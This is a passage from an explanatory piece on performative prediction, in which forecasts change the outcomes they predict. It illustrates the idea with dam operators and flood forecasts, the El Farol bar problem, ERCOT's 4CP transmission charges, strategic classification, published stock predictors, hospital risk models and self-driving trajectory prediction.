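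Repeated retraining can make the bound worse, because the part that depends on m/n grows with each round. This growth levels off if ε × (1 + L) is below 1 and otherwise continues without limit, where L measures how much the retrained model changes when its data change. For a forecast that equals the average peak, L is 1, so the growth levels off only if ε is below 0.5, the same limit as in Brown and colleagues' example with memory.

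In the worst case, the sample and the population respond to the forecasts in opposite ways. Operators at the test dams might trust the new model and time their releases to match its forecasts, which would make it look very accurate there. Operators elsewhere might use the same forecasts to prevent the predicted floods. The forecaster would have trained the model in what Rodemann and colleagues call an "empirical echo chamber".

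Rodemann and colleagues illustrate the bounds with German employment records. Job centres can use predictions of long-term unemployment to decide who gets training, which may help them find work. In a sample of 60,147 people who lost their jobs in 2012, the records of 1,816, or 3%, changed within 14 days. From this the researchers calculated, with 95% confidence, that the model's error in the population would exceed its error in the sample by at most 0.3. The changed records accounted for 0.29 of that, and the limited sample size for 0.01. The error measure is logistic loss, on which always predicting a 50% chance scores 0.69, so 0.3 is a wide margin. The historical data don't include the predictions that job centres used, so the calculation can't show how many of the 1,816 changes were due to predictions, and the researchers present it only as an illustration.

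According to a corollary of their results, a forecaster gets the best guarantee for a new population by using the original model, from before any retraining, and using the later rounds only to estimate how many people will respond. Suppose a forecaster deploys four versions of a model at 100 dams, and 10, 4, 6 and 4 operators respond. Based on the largest number alone, the forecaster can be 95% confident that fewer than 15% of operators elsewhere will respond. Pooling all four rounds lowers that limit to 8%.

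This advice is based on the guarantee, which favors the original model because it has to allow for the worst possible response. The retrained model may still have the smaller error in practice. In the flood example with a strength of 0.5, if the other operators responded exactly as the first one did, the original forecast of 600 would be wrong by 100 at their dams. The forecast after four retrainings, 537.5, would be wrong by about 6. A forecaster with good evidence that operators elsewhere behave similarly would do better to use the retrained model.

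### How well does the theory fit rivers?

Retraining requires repeated observations of how people respond. In the flood example, the forecast took four retrainings to come within 5 units of the stable value, and each required data from a winter with comparable storms. If such storms came once in ten years, the four retrainings would take about 40 years. By then the operators, the manual and perhaps the dam would have changed. The smaller storms in between wouldn't help much, because they don't prompt the same response.

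Many dam operators also use thresholds, which violate the assumption that a small change in the forecast causes only a small change in the outcome. Farina and Perdomo cite similar evidence from public schools in Wisconsin, where students whose predicted score is below a cutoff get extra help, and the likelihood of graduating jumps at that cutoff. Their theorem allows for such jumps, but only if the forecaster is willing to choose between models at random.

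Some versions of the theory assume, for simplicity, that forecasts change the outcomes but not the model's inputs. This is true for a river model that uses only weather data, because a flood forecast doesn't change the rain. These versions usually also assume that each forecast affects only its own outcome, which is false for rivers with reservoirs. An operator who empties a reservoir because of Monday's forecast has more room for Thursday's storm, and the released water raises the river at every town downstream.

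Researchers have hardly tested any of this outside simulations. Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no dataset that records how outcomes changed as a real institution deployed one model after another. Most experiments take an ordinary dataset and make up how people respond to the predictions. Without such records for a dam, a forecaster can't tell whether its operator's response strength is closer to 0.5 or 1.2. Retraining on the latest data works well at 0.5, but at 1.2 it leads to a flood in the town every second winter.

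## What changes when others compete with the forecaster?

The operator of a flood dam changes the river in response to a forecast but gains nothing when the forecast is wrong. Drivers who crowd onto a road because an app recommended it also gain nothing from a wrong forecast. As Kehrenberg and colleagues point out, these drivers make the app's travel-time forecast wrong without trying to manipulate anything.

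Some people gain when a forecast is wrong, or when few others have it. They may try to outguess its other users, alter the data that go into it, or copy it until it is no longer profitable. One way to tell them apart from people who merely respond to a forecast is to imagine that the forecaster publishes everything, including how the model works. The dam operator would be better off, but a trader who profits from a private forecast would lose that profit.

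### A bar with room for sixty

The economist Brian Arthur invented a problem of this kind, inspired by El Farol, a bar in Santa Fe. In *Inductive Reasoning and Bounded Rationality* (Arthur, 1994), 100 people decide each week whether to go to the bar. The evening is enjoyable if fewer than 60 come, so people go if they expect fewer than 60 and stay home if they expect more. They can't consult each other, and they know only how many came in past weeks.

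Suppose a forecaster publishes an attendance figure and everyone believes it. If the figure is below 60, all 100 people go to the bar, and if it is above 60, nobody goes, so the forecast is wrong either way. (Arthur doesn't specify what people do if they expect exactly 60.) A better model of the crowd wouldn't help, because the forecast fails when everyone acts on it.

Arthur then simulated people who didn't share a forecast. He wrote several dozen simple prediction rules, such as "the same as last week", "the average of the last four weeks" and "the same as five weeks ago", and gave each person a random handful. Each week, each person acted on whichever of their rules had been most accurate so far. Attendance kept changing weekly, but its average always settled at 60. On average, 40% of the rules in use predicted more than 60 people and 60% predicted fewer, though people kept switching rules.

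According to Arthur, a lopsided mix of rules corrects itself. If 70% of the rules kept predicting a crowd, only about 30 people would come. Rules that predicted about 30 would then look accurate, more people would adopt them, and attendance would rise. This works only if the rules are varied enough. If every rule predicted fewer than 60, all 100 people would come every week.

Attendance near the bar's capacity doesn't show that people are good forecasters. *Shedding light on El Farol* found that even "zero-intelligence" agents, which follow fixed rules, settle around that capacity. Chance could also produce this result. If each of 100 people went with a probability of 0.6, attendance would average 60 and typically vary by about 5 in either direction.

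A forecaster can therefore predict average attendance but will struggle to predict attendance in a given week. Always predicting 60 gives an NSE of about 0. A forecaster who found a pattern could do better, but only by keeping it private. In Arthur's simulation, cycles disappeared quickly because people who expected a crowd every third week stayed home that week. The simulation had no randomness after it started, so an outsider who knew everyone's rules could have predicted every week perfectly, as long as the people deciding whether to go didn't learn the predictions.

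### Guessing the peak in Texas

Large electricity users in Texas have a similar problem, with a lot of money at stake. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) runs most of the state's grid. Under a rule called "four coincident peak", or 4CP, a customer's share of transmission costs depends on its demand when the whole system's demand peaks in each of June, July, August and September. A factory or data centre that cuts its demand at those moments pays less for transmission throughout the following year.

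Large electricity users forecast each month's peak in demand because nobody knows for certain when it occurred until the month ends. Grid Status' *ERCOT's 4CP Summer Demand Roller Coaster Takes Off as Storage Flips Outcomes* explains that these users can then prevent the predicted peak by cutting their demand.

The best public figures on the size of the cuts are for "large flexible loads", users that can change their demand quickly. ERCOT's long-term demand forecast, the *2025 LTLF Report* (2025), puts their demand at about 3,700 megawatts. Its summer pattern, which draws on their past behaviour, shows this falling by half in the hours when peaks usually occur. That cut of about 1,850 megawatts is about 2% of the system's August 2023 peak of roughly 85,500 megawatts. Other industrial users also respond to the charge, so the total could be larger.

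A 2% cut is enough to move a peak if demand is nearly flat for a few hours. In this invented example, the flexible users can cut 1,850 megawatts in any hour they choose.

| Hours when users cut | Demand at 4 pm | 5 pm | 6 pm | Peak | Users' demand at the peak |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 84,400 | 85,000 | 84,000 | 5 pm | Full |
| 5 pm | 84,400 | 83,150 | 84,000 | 4 pm | Full |
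| 4 and 5 pm | 82,550 | 83,150 | 84,000 | 6 pm | Full |
| 4, 5 and 6 pm | 82,550 | 83,150 | 82,150 | 5 pm | Half |

If all the users rely on the same correct forecast of a 5 pm peak, they lose an hour of production and still pay the full charge. A single small user who knew the others' plans could avoid the charge by cutting at 4 pm instead. Without that knowledge, the safest choice is to cut for the whole afternoon. ERCOT's forecasters see signs of this. Butler reports in *Forecasting Large Load Behavior in Operations* that the dramatic cuts can start earlier in the afternoon from June to September because of 4CP, whereas daytime demand from these users usually varies little in other months.

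That seasonal contrast suggests that the charge causes much of the afternoon cut, but summer afternoons differ in other ways that could also contribute. In ERCOT's summer pattern, these users' consumption falls even further, to 15%, when net load peaks. Net load is demand minus wind and solar output, and it often peaks in the evening, when solar output drops. ERCOT's *Strategic Discussion on Resource Adequacy and the Role of Demand Response* (2026) concludes that the 4CP charge doesn't drive cuts at those times, even though the system is then under the most stress. High prices are a more likely reason, since these users also respond strongly to them.

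Large users are competing with each other, not trying to fool ERCOT's forecasters. They compete because the transmission companies have fixed costs to recover. Regulators set each company's rate by dividing its approved costs by the total demand at the peaks, so if some users cut their share of that demand, the rate eventually rises for everyone else.

A 2025 Texas law requires regulators to amend the rule by 31 December 2026, according to Mondaq's *Request for Comments on Texas PUCT Draft Report Regarding Transmission Cost Recovery*. In July 2026 the Public Utility Commission of Texas published a proposal, *Rulemaking to Update Wholesale and IOU Retail Transmission Cost Recovery*, and invited comments until 11 August. The proposal would count the peaks of all twelve months, so one lucky guess would affect a twelfth of the bill instead of a quarter. Large new customers would also have a minimum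 billing demand, which they couldn't reduce by cutting their power use at the right moment.

Such a change would create a new problem for anyone who forecasts demand with a model trained on past data. For example, the model would have learned that large users run steadily through the day in March. If March's peak began to affect the bill, some of them might cut their demand then too, while those at the minimum would have less reason to cut in August.

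### Changing the inputs

People can also compete with a forecaster by changing the information the model uses. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a school that selects students partly by the number of books in their parents' home. This number is a good predictor of success at school, but once parents know it counts, they can fill the attic with books nobody reads.

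Hardt and colleagues treat this as a game between a "Jury" and a "Contestant":

1. The Jury publishes a rule that accepts or rejects each applicant.
2. The Contestant, who represents the applicants, sees the rule and may change an applicant's features at a known cost.
3. The Jury scores a point for each applicant whose result matches what the applicant deserved before making any changes.

Acceptance is worth 1 to an applicant and rejection −1, so a rejected applicant will pay anything less than 2 to get in. The Jury knows this and can allow for it. In an invented version of the school example, students do well if their home had more than 200 books to begin with, and each extra book costs 0.02, so a family will buy up to 99 books to get a child accepted.

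| Books at home | Should the school accept? | Result if the rule requires 200 | Result if the rule requires 300 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80 | No | Rejected | Rejected |
| 150 | No | Buys 50, accepted | Rejected |
| 250 | Yes | Accepted | Buys 50, accepted |
| 350 | Yes | Accepted | Accepted |

The obvious cutoff of 200 admits the wrong student, while a cutoff of 300 gets all four right. The higher cutoff would look worse on the original data because it would reject the family with 250 books. It also makes a deserving family buy 50 useless books to get a place, an expense the Jury's score leaves out.

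Hardt and colleagues prove that the Jury can efficiently find a nearly optimal rule when costs have a simple structure like this one, in which each set of features has its own cost. For general costs, finding such a rule is computationally intractable under standard assumptions. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* shows that even finding a local optimum, a rule that no small change would improve, can be intractable.

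The researchers also tested the approach on 7,076 posts from a Brazilian social network, half of them spam. They simulated spammers changing features such as the number of words or links, with the difficulty of these changes differing somewhat from what the algorithm assumed. Their classifier was more accurate than a standard one even when the spammers changed relatively little. Because the spammers' changes were simulated, the test doesn't show how actual spammers would have reacted.

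Keeping the rule secret is a common defence, but Hardt and colleagues consider it fragile. Information about the rule can leak, and outsiders can often work it out by watching who gets accepted.

A river forecast based only on weather is hard to manipulate in this way, because no irrigator can change the rainfall record. Adding human decisions to the inputs could make it easier. Suppose a water agency asked farmers how much they planned to pump, used the answers to forecast a shortage, and divided the water according to those plans. Each farmer would have a reason to exaggerate, and the forecast could become less accurate than one that ignored the answers.

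### Copying a forecast until it stops paying

Traders can make a forecast less profitable just by using it, without altering its inputs. Suppose a stock costs $100 today and a new method correctly predicts that it will cost $110 in a month. The first person to buy it earns 10%. If many traders learn the method, they might push today's price up to $108, and the next buyer would earn less than 2% even though the forecast of $110 would still be correct.

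Finance researchers have published many such methods, which gives them an unusual way to measure this effect. In *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, David McLean and Jeffrey Pontiff (2016) studied 97 published predictors of stock returns. For each predictor, they examined a portfolio that buys the stocks with the highest predicted returns and bets against those with the lowest. They compared its returns over three periods: the years covered by the original study, the years from then until publication, and the years after publication.

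Compared with the original study years, average returns were 26% lower between those years and publication, and 58% lower after publication. A predictor that had earned 1% a month would have earned 0.74% and then 0.42%.

The gap before publication matters because data mining could also explain the fall in returns. If researchers test 1,000 worthless predictors, about 50 will pass a 5% significance test by luck, and journals may publish those. Their returns will vanish as soon as the original data end, whether or not anyone trades on them. McLean and Pontiff therefore treat the 26% fall before publication as an upper limit on the effect of data mining, since traders who already knew about the predictor may have caused some of it. They attribute the further 32 percentage points to traders who learned from the publications. In support of this, more of the return survived among stocks that are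 risky or expensive to trade, where copying is harder.

In a later study, *Anomalies across the globe* (2020), Heiko Jacobs and Sebastian Müller tested 241 predictors in 39 stock markets and found a reliable fall in returns after publication only in the United States. Investors elsewhere could read the same papers, so publication alone doesn't seem to be enough to reduce returns. Traders also have to be able to act on the research cheaply, and obstacles to trading may have protected the returns in other countries.

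Andrew Chen, Alejandro Lopez-Lira and Tom Zimmermann (2022) present a more serious challenge in *Does Peer-Reviewed Research Help Predict Stock Returns?* They searched 29,000 accounting ratios by computer for ones that had predicted returns in the past. The selected ratios kept about half of their predictive power in later years, roughly the same as published predictors. Academic publication can't explain the decline in ratios that no journal had written about. Possible explanations include luck in the original data, traders finding the same patterns themselves, and a general increase in how quickly prices reflect information.

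The fall in returns is therefore much better established than its cause. McLean and Pontiff's 32 points are a reasonable estimate of the effect of copying if nothing else changed around publication, but the mined ratios suggest that something else did. The cause matters less to someone who wants to use a published predictor, because either explanation implies lower returns than in the original study.

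### Several forecasters at once

Forecasters can also disrupt each other's forecasts even when nobody copies or games a forecast, because each one changes the data that the others learn from. *Multiplayer Performative Prediction* (Narang, Faulkner and colleagues, 2022) extends the theory of retraining to this situation. One of its examples is a set of navigation apps, each forecasting travel times that depend on where the others send their users.

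For a single forecaster, the condition that guarantees that retraining settles down is εβ/γ < 1. With several forecasters who each care only about their own errors, it becomes

√[Σ (εᵢβᵢ/γᵢ)²] < 1

where the sum runs over the forecasters and εᵢ measures how far forecaster i's data can move when the whole set of forecasts changes.

Take the gradual operator from the flood example, this time with a response strength of 0.6. If one service publishes forecasts, retraining each winter leads to a stable forecast of 525. Now suppose that a second service starts up, and the operator responds to each forecast separately with a strength of 0.6:

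peak = 600 − 0.6 × (first forecast − 400) − 0.6 × (second forecast − 400)

Here each εᵢ is about 0.85 and β/γ is 1, so the left side of the condition is 1.2 and the guarantee no longer holds. If both services start at 600, their forecasts swing between 600 and 360 forever, as a single service's did at a strength of 1.2. Either service's forecasts would have settled if it had been the only one.

Adding forecasters can make things worse if it strengthens the total response, but it doesn't always do that. If the operator averages the two forecasts and responds to the average with a strength of 0.6, the left side is 0.6 and both forecasts settle at 525. Farina and Perdomo show that their weaker kind of stability, in which forecasters choose at random among past models, extends to several forecasters.

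Competitors have to decide how much of this feedback to model. Narang and colleagues simulated two ride-hailing companies using data on Uber and Lyft trips in Boston. Each company set prices at 11 locations, and its prices affected demand for both companies. When the companies kept retraining as though demand didn't depend on prices, their combined result was about 83% of the best possible. When each accounted for its effect on demand, they reached a Nash equilibrium, where neither could gain by changing its prices alone, and their combined result was 90% of the best possible.

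When one or both companies ignored only the rival's influence, both earned less than at the Nash equilibrium. But when one company ignored all the effects of prices on demand, a rival that modelled them profited from the mistake, earning more than at the equilibrium. The simulation can't show how large these gains and losses would be in practice, because the researchers assumed, rather than measured, that a 50% price rise cuts demand by 75%.

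### A race for water

Irrigators can end up competing in a similar way when they hear that water will be short. In the hypothetical example, farmers hurry to fill their ponds when a forecast below 40 units leads them to expect a pumping ban. Suppose there are ten farmers, each pond holds 2 units, and filling one costs money, so it is worthwhile only if a ban is coming.

| Farmers who believe a forecast of a ban and fill their ponds | Flow | Ban? |
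| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50 | No |
| 5 | 40 | No |
| 6 | 38 | Yes |
| 10 | 30 | Yes |

At the bar, people want to do the opposite of what they expect from the others, so a belief they all share turns out to be wrong. The farmers instead want to do what the others do, because anyone who waits until the ban starts will have an empty pond, and this makes a shared belief come true. Mixed beliefs kept the bar close to its capacity, but on this river they make the outcome depend on a single farmer, because a forecast of a ban would be wrong if five farmers believed it and right if six did.

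The race also depends on how the authorities share out the water. If they counted the water in each pond against that farm's later allowance, farms would gain nothing by filling their ponds early, and the same forecast could leave the river at 50.

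## Do the same failures appear in medicine and driving?

Doctors treat patients whom a model flags as high-risk, and drivers brake or speed up in response to a self-driving car that is predicting what they will do. Neither doctors nor drivers gain when the prediction is wrong. Both fields measure outcomes well, since hospitals record which patients died and a car's sensors track where nearby vehicles went. If the failures on rivers came only from poor records or from competition, they should mostly disappear in these fields.

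### A more accurate model and more deaths

Clinical predictions can be self-defeating or self-fulfilling, as Fybish and Susnjak illustrate with two kinds of hospital model. A warning that a patient will soon be back in hospital can prompt follow-up care that keeps the patient at home. A prediction of death can lead doctors to withdraw treatment, and the patient then dies as predicted.

Hospitals often judge such models by the area under the curve (AUC). For a model that predicts survival, this is the chance that a randomly chosen survivor had a higher predicted chance of survival than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) proves that a model's AUC can rise after a hospital starts using it,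 even though it is harming patients.

Their example is a medical centre that gives radiotherapy to everyone with end-stage cancer and wants to spare some of them the side effects. It trains a model on past patients to predict six-month survival from how fast the tumour grows. Patients with slow-growing tumours live longer, so the centre keeps giving them radiotherapy and stops giving it to the others. But radiotherapy works better on fast-growing tumours, and in this example it does nothing for slow-growing ones. The numbers below are invented.

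| Tumour | Patients | Survivors when everyone had radiotherapy | Survivors when only slow-growing tumours get it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Slow-growing | 100 | 60 | 60 |
| Fast-growing | 100 | 40 | 20 |
| AUC of the model | | 0.60 | 0.71 |

Twenty more patients die within six months, and the model's AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.71. The patients who lose an effective treatment are the ones the model already ranked lower, so the gap between the groups widens. Treating only the fast-growing tumours would spare 100 people the side effects without causing any more deaths. The centre couldn't learn this from its own records, because all of its past patients had received the therapy.

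Comparing the model's probabilities with the results does show that something has changed, because the model still predicts 40 survivors in a group where only 20 now survive. A model is calibrated if its probabilities match the results. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is calibrated both before and after a hospital adopts it, the hospital either didn't change anyone's treatment or changed it only where treatment makes no difference. A calibrated model that improves treatment therefore has to lose its calibration, and a hospital that insists on stable calibration would reject it.

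AUC can also fall because a model is helping. Suppose doctors used to treat nobody for a complication and now treat the patients with the highest predicted risk. If the treatment works, those patients do better, so the difference in outcomes between high-risk and low-risk patients shrinks and AUC falls. But if doctors used to treat everyone and now treat only high-risk patients, the same fall would mean that low-risk patients had lost a treatment they needed. Interpreting the change therefore requires knowing what doctors did before.

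The proofs cover a simple case, with one yes-or-no characteristic and doctors who previously treated either everyone or no one. Real treatment policies are more complicated, so the results show what can happen, but not how often. Van Amsterdam and colleagues say the best test is a trial that gives the model to some randomly chosen caregivers and not to others, then compares how their patients fare.

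### When successful treatment looks like a false alarm

A hospital that monitors its model has the same problem as a forecaster whose warning prevents a flood. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) simulated a model whose true accuracy never changed. When the model led doctors to treat an extra 16% of patients, two common measures of accuracy came out too low. Sensitivity, the share of bad outcomes that the model flags, was about 40% too low, and the share of alerts that proved correct was about 65% too low.

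They also derive a correction:

true share of correct alerts = observed share + (reduction in the rate of bad outcomes / share of patients flagged)

Suppose a model flags 100 of 1,000 patients, and 50 of those 100 would develop a complication without treatment. Doctors prevent 30 of the complications, so the hospital sees only 20 and concludes that 20% of the alerts were correct. Acting on the alerts lowered the complication rate among all patients by 0.03, and the model flagged 0.1 of all patients. The true share of correct alerts is therefore 0.20 + 0.03/0.1, or 50%.

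The 0.03 is hard to find because the hospital needs a separate estimate of how well the treatment works. Doctors tend to treat the sickest patients, so a simple comparison of treated and untreated patients can make a good treatment look harmful. A statistician can adjust for recorded differences between the groups, but no test can rule out unrecorded ones. Withholding the model's output for randomly chosen patients would avoid this problem, but Ansari and colleagues point out that this becomes ethically difficult once doctors rely on the model.

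### Retraining on patients whom the model helped save

Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022), in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, simulated what happens when a hospital retrains a model on outcomes that the model has changed. They used records of 130,000 patients from two hospital systems. In one experiment, the model predicted deaths after admission to intensive care:

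1. Split the records into ten periods of equal length and train a model on the first.
2. Use the model in the next period, with an alert threshold meant to catch 90% of deaths.
3. For a chosen share of the patients whom the model correctly flagged, change the recorded outcome from death to survival, as if doctors had saved them.
4. Retrain the model with the changed outcomes left in the record, and repeat.

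Even when doctors saved only 5% of the correctly flagged patients, AUC after one retraining was 0.74, compared with 0.82 if nobody had acted on the model. Specificity, the share of survivors whom the model correctly leaves unflagged, was 0.27 instead of 0.44, so out of 1,000 patients who would survive anyway, the retrained model would raise a false alarm for 730 instead of 560. The retrained models also tended to underestimate risk, as expected when the record includes dangerously ill patients whom doctors saved.

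This effect is surprisingly large for such a small change to the record, and another assumption may explain part of it. Vaid and colleagues also assumed that 1% of the patients whom the model had correctly left unflagged died because staff neglected them. These patients looked healthy in the data, so a model can catch such deaths only by flagging many more people. The size of the effect is therefore uncertain, and the simulation involved no real doctors.

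The researchers tried giving the model data on which patients had received care because of a prediction, and they also tried dropping those patients from the training data. Neither fix fully restored specificity.

A model can also damage the data used to train a different model. In another experiment, a hospital first used a model that predicts kidney injury, then trained a new one to predict death. Of 1,074 deaths in the new model's training data, 404 had followed a kidney injury. When doctors acted successfully on half of the correct kidney alerts, the data contained 185 fewer deaths, and the new model's specificity fell from 0.63 to 0.54 before anyone had used it. The published version of the study also found that two models in use at once reduced each other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28%, according to I.M. Matters (2023), a medical news outlet. Treatment prompted by one model changes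 the patient's condition, so the other model's earlier prediction may no longer apply.

Retraining can help when a model's predictions don't affect the outcomes. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* tested a model that predicts which emergency patients will need a hospital bed. Over a simulated six years, retraining twice a year raised its average AUC from 0.875 to 0.893. The admissions were historical, so the predictions couldn't have influenced them. This result fits the theory of performative prediction, in which retraining handles outside changes well but can fail when the model itself changes the outcomes.

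### Accurate predictions of recorded traffic

Many self-driving cars predict where nearby vehicles and pedestrians will go over the next few seconds, then plan a path around them. Researchers usually test the predictor on recorded traffic by measuring the average distance between predicted and actual positions. They call this an open-loop test because nothing in the recording changes in response to the prediction. In a closed-loop test, the predictions help steer a simulated car, so a bad prediction can lead to a crash.

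An invented example shows how a predictor can do well on recordings and still lead to bad plans. A car is trying to merge into a busy lane, and the driver behind the gap may or may not make room. The recordings contain many human drivers in the same position.

| What the merging driver did | Share of recordings | How often the other driver made room |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Merged | 20% | 90% |
| Waited | 80% | 10% |
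| All recordings | 100% | 26% |

A predictor that isn't given the car's plan to merge or wait should put the chance that the other driver makes room at 26%, which matches the recordings. But a planner that relies on this figure will treat merging as likely to fail, so the car will wait. Other drivers will then make room only 10% of the time, and the caution will seem justified. *Driving is a Game* (Distelzweig, Wang and colleagues, 2025) notes that systems that predict first and plan afterwards tend to be too cautious because their predictions don't account for the car's own plan.

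*What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?* (Tran, Wu and colleagues, 2023) measures how much the two kinds of test disagree. The researchers paired eight predictors with two planners in a simulator where other road users reacted to the car. Average error on recorded data had no significant correlation with how safely, smoothly and quickly the car drove, but the same error measured during the drive correlated strongly. They attribute 77% of the disagreement for one planner and 70% for the other to the "dynamics gap", which arises because each predictor makes the car drive differently and so changes what other drivers do.

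The effects the researchers list for each cause add up to more than the total disagreement, so those percentages aren't shares of a whole. Computing speed also mattered. When the simulator ran in real time, the more sophisticated planner did best with a predictor that assumed everyone would keep their current speed. The neural networks took longer to compute, which left the planner less time.

### How much of the gap comes from other drivers' reactions?

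Some of the gap remains even when nobody reacts. Bouzidi, Schlauch and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the Loop*, tested predictors in 50 simulated scenes where the other cars replayed their recorded movements whatever the self-driving car did. The predictor that ranked fifth of six neural networks on recorded data led to the best driving when paired with a planner that prepares for several possible futures. Its collision rate was 2%, compared with 6% for the most accurate predictor, though in 50 scenes that is one collision against three.

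The researchers also gave the planners perfect predictions of the other cars' movements. A simpler planner, which considers only the most likely future, still collided in 12% of scenes. Predictions that jumped from one moment to the next seemed to make this planner drive badly, and the usual accuracy scores don't measure these jumps.

Other drivers' reactions do matter, though. *CaRL* (2025) reports that planners trained to imitate human drivers scored 85 to 90 out of 100 in replayed traffic but had difficulty adapting when other cars reacted. A planner that learned from rewards scored about 91 whether or not other cars reacted.

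Simulated drivers may not react as people do, and a simulated test of a self-driving car is only as reliable as its model of other road users. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024) describes the widely used nuPlan simulator, in which reactive cars follow the centre of their lane and adjust their speed by a fixed car-following formula. Pedestrians and cyclists don't react at all, because their behaviour is hard to model. In *nuPlan-R*, Peng, Yao and colleagues (2025) replaced the formula with drivers that a neural network had learned from real traffic. On difficult scenes, with the same planner steering the self-driving car, its collision rate was 2.33% with the formula and 1.45% with the learned drivers. The researchers also report that the advantages of learning-based planners in complex traffic are clearer in tests with the learned drivers.

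Better scoring can make recorded data more useful. In *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared published results for systems that plan the car's own path. For seven systems, they report a rank correlation of only −0.36 between distance from the human driver's path and closed-loop driving score. A correlation of −1 would mean that a smaller distance always went with a better score. The seven pairs of scores in their table give an even weaker correlation of about −0.14. One reason is that distance penalises good alternatives. A car that overtakes safely where the human driver waited gets a large error, as the survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) explains.

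A newer score, which checks whether the planned path causes a collision, leaves the road or makes too little progress, had a correlation of 0.90 with closed-loop driving across eight systems. It too uses replayed traffic, so a test in which other drivers don't react can still rank planners fairly well. But the system with the best safety scores came third on the recorded test and fifth in closed-loop driving, where it lost points for going too slowly. The correlation is also imprecise because so few systems were tested.

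### Predicting how others will respond to a plan

In the merging example, the planner needs the 90% and the 10% separately. A conditional forecast provides them by predicting what would happen after each action the car might take. *PRECOG* (Rhinehart, McAllister and colleagues, 2019) was among the early papers to do this with a neural network, which predicted how other drivers would respond to the car's goal. *Conditional Prediction by Simulation for Automated Driving* (Konstantinidis, Sackmann and colleagues, 2025) runs a small traffic simulation for each path the car might take to see how the simulated drivers respond.

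The predictions can differ a lot depending on the car's plan. In a scene from *Conditional Predictive Behavior Planning with Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Human-like Autonomous Driving* (2022), the network predicts that another vehicle will go first if the car yields, and that the other vehicle will yield if the car goes. In other scenes, the network predicts that other drivers will fail to react and will run into the car.

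Distelzweig and colleagues let the car and the other drivers adapt to each other. Their method starts with several possible paths for each of them, with a probability for every path. It then goes through the road users one at a time and updates their paths:

new weight = old weight × e^(confidence × reward)

The reward is higher for paths that make progress comfortably and avoid the paths the others are likely to take. After several rounds, each road user's likely paths are roughly the best response to everyone else's. The confidence falls when a real driver's movements fit the original prediction better than the updated one, and the car then returns to more cautious driving. In simulated lane changes that required much interaction, the method scored 11% higher than the best earlier planners. The method depends on the assumed rewards, much as simulated farmers depend on the rules researchers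 write for them.

A conditional forecast learned from recordings can still be wrong about what an action would cause. According to *Outcome-Aware Agents* (2026), such a forecast gives the true effect of an action if the model's inputs describe the full situation, its training data include enough examples of the relevant actions, and nothing unobserved influences both the action and the outcome. Suppose the human drivers in the recordings merged mainly when the other driver waved them in, and the sensors didn't record the wave. The 90% would then apply only to drivers who wave, and a car that merged without waiting for a wave could cause crashes. A model trained on patients' records can make the same error when doctors choose treatments for reasons they don't write down.

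### Why rivers are harder

The table compares typical cases in the three fields.

| | Rivers | Medicine | Driving |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who decides? | Dam operators, farmers and cities | Doctors and nurses | Other drivers, cyclists and pedestrians |
| Is the decision recorded? | Often not, or not publicly | Treatment usually is, but not always the reason for it | Movements are, if sensors can see them, but intentions aren't |
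| How fast is the response? | Hours or days for a dam, years for a change of crops | Minutes to months | Seconds or less |
| How often does the situation recur? | A dangerous storm may come once in several years | Thousands of patients a year in a large hospital system | Many times on a single trip |
| Are experiments possible? | Rarely, because a wrong flood forecast can endanger a town | Yes, with randomly chosen doctors, within ethical limits | Yes, in simulators and to a lesser extent on roads |

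Predictions in river forecasting, medicine and driving are all less reliable when people's decisions change the outcome or are missing from the model's inputs. This is true even where records are good and nobody gains from the model's errors. But hospitals and carmakers have advantages that river forecasters lack.

Hospitals record doctors' orders, which can help show how an alert affected care. Some sepsis alerts, for example, link to a set of recommended orders that a clinician launches by ticking a box, according to *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows*. A hospital could use these records to find out which patients' care changed because of an alert. Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?*, which presents the work of Vaid and colleagues, stresses the need to track these patients. Few river forecasters could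 trace how their forecasts affected decisions at every dam and canal upstream.

River forecasters often lack records of dam operators' decisions, whereas hospitals keep good records of treatment. With such records, forecasters could calculate the immediate effects of those decisions. When an operator holds back a million cubic metres of water, the river just below the dam carries a million cubic metres less, and a good river model can estimate what would have happened otherwise. The effect of a treatment is less certain, because a doctor who gives a drug can't know whether that patient would have survived without it.

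Better records from dams wouldn't make up for how rarely each dam faces a large flood. Researchers can average over thousands of patients and many doctors in a hospital. The nuPlan simulator draws on more than 1,300 hours of recorded driving, from which researchers can learn how people usually react when a car cuts in. A dam may have one operator and only a handful of large floods on record. Networks trained on hundreds of dams can learn what operators commonly do, but they have few examples of how any particular operator responds to a forecast of a severe flood.

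## What can a forecaster do about it?

A forecaster has to know what is causing the errors before choosing a remedy. A record of a dam's releases helps when the operator's decisions are missing from the data, but it helps much less when the operator has just adopted a new rule or waits for the forecast before deciding.

### Asking the operators

In northern California, dam operators tell river forecasters what they plan to release. Oroville Dam on the Feather River and New Bullards Bar Dam on the Yuba help protect the neighbouring towns of Marysville and Yuba City from floods. Hartman, Ford and colleagues, in *Forecast-coordinated Operations for the Yuba-Feather River and Reservoir System*, describe what happens during a flood:

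1. The National Weather Service's California Nevada River Forecast Center and the state water department forecast the flow into each reservoir and the runoff that enters the rivers below the dams.
2. The operators decide how much to release now, and how much to release later if the forecasts are correct.
3. They send these plans to the forecasters.
4. The forecasters add the planned releases to the other runoff, calculate water levels downstream and publish them.

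Reservoir operators and river forecasters need each other's numbers. New Bullards Bar controls only about a third of the Yuba's watershed, so its operators need to know how much water will reach Marysville from the rest. The forecasters can't reasonably predict the reservoir's releases with their own river model.

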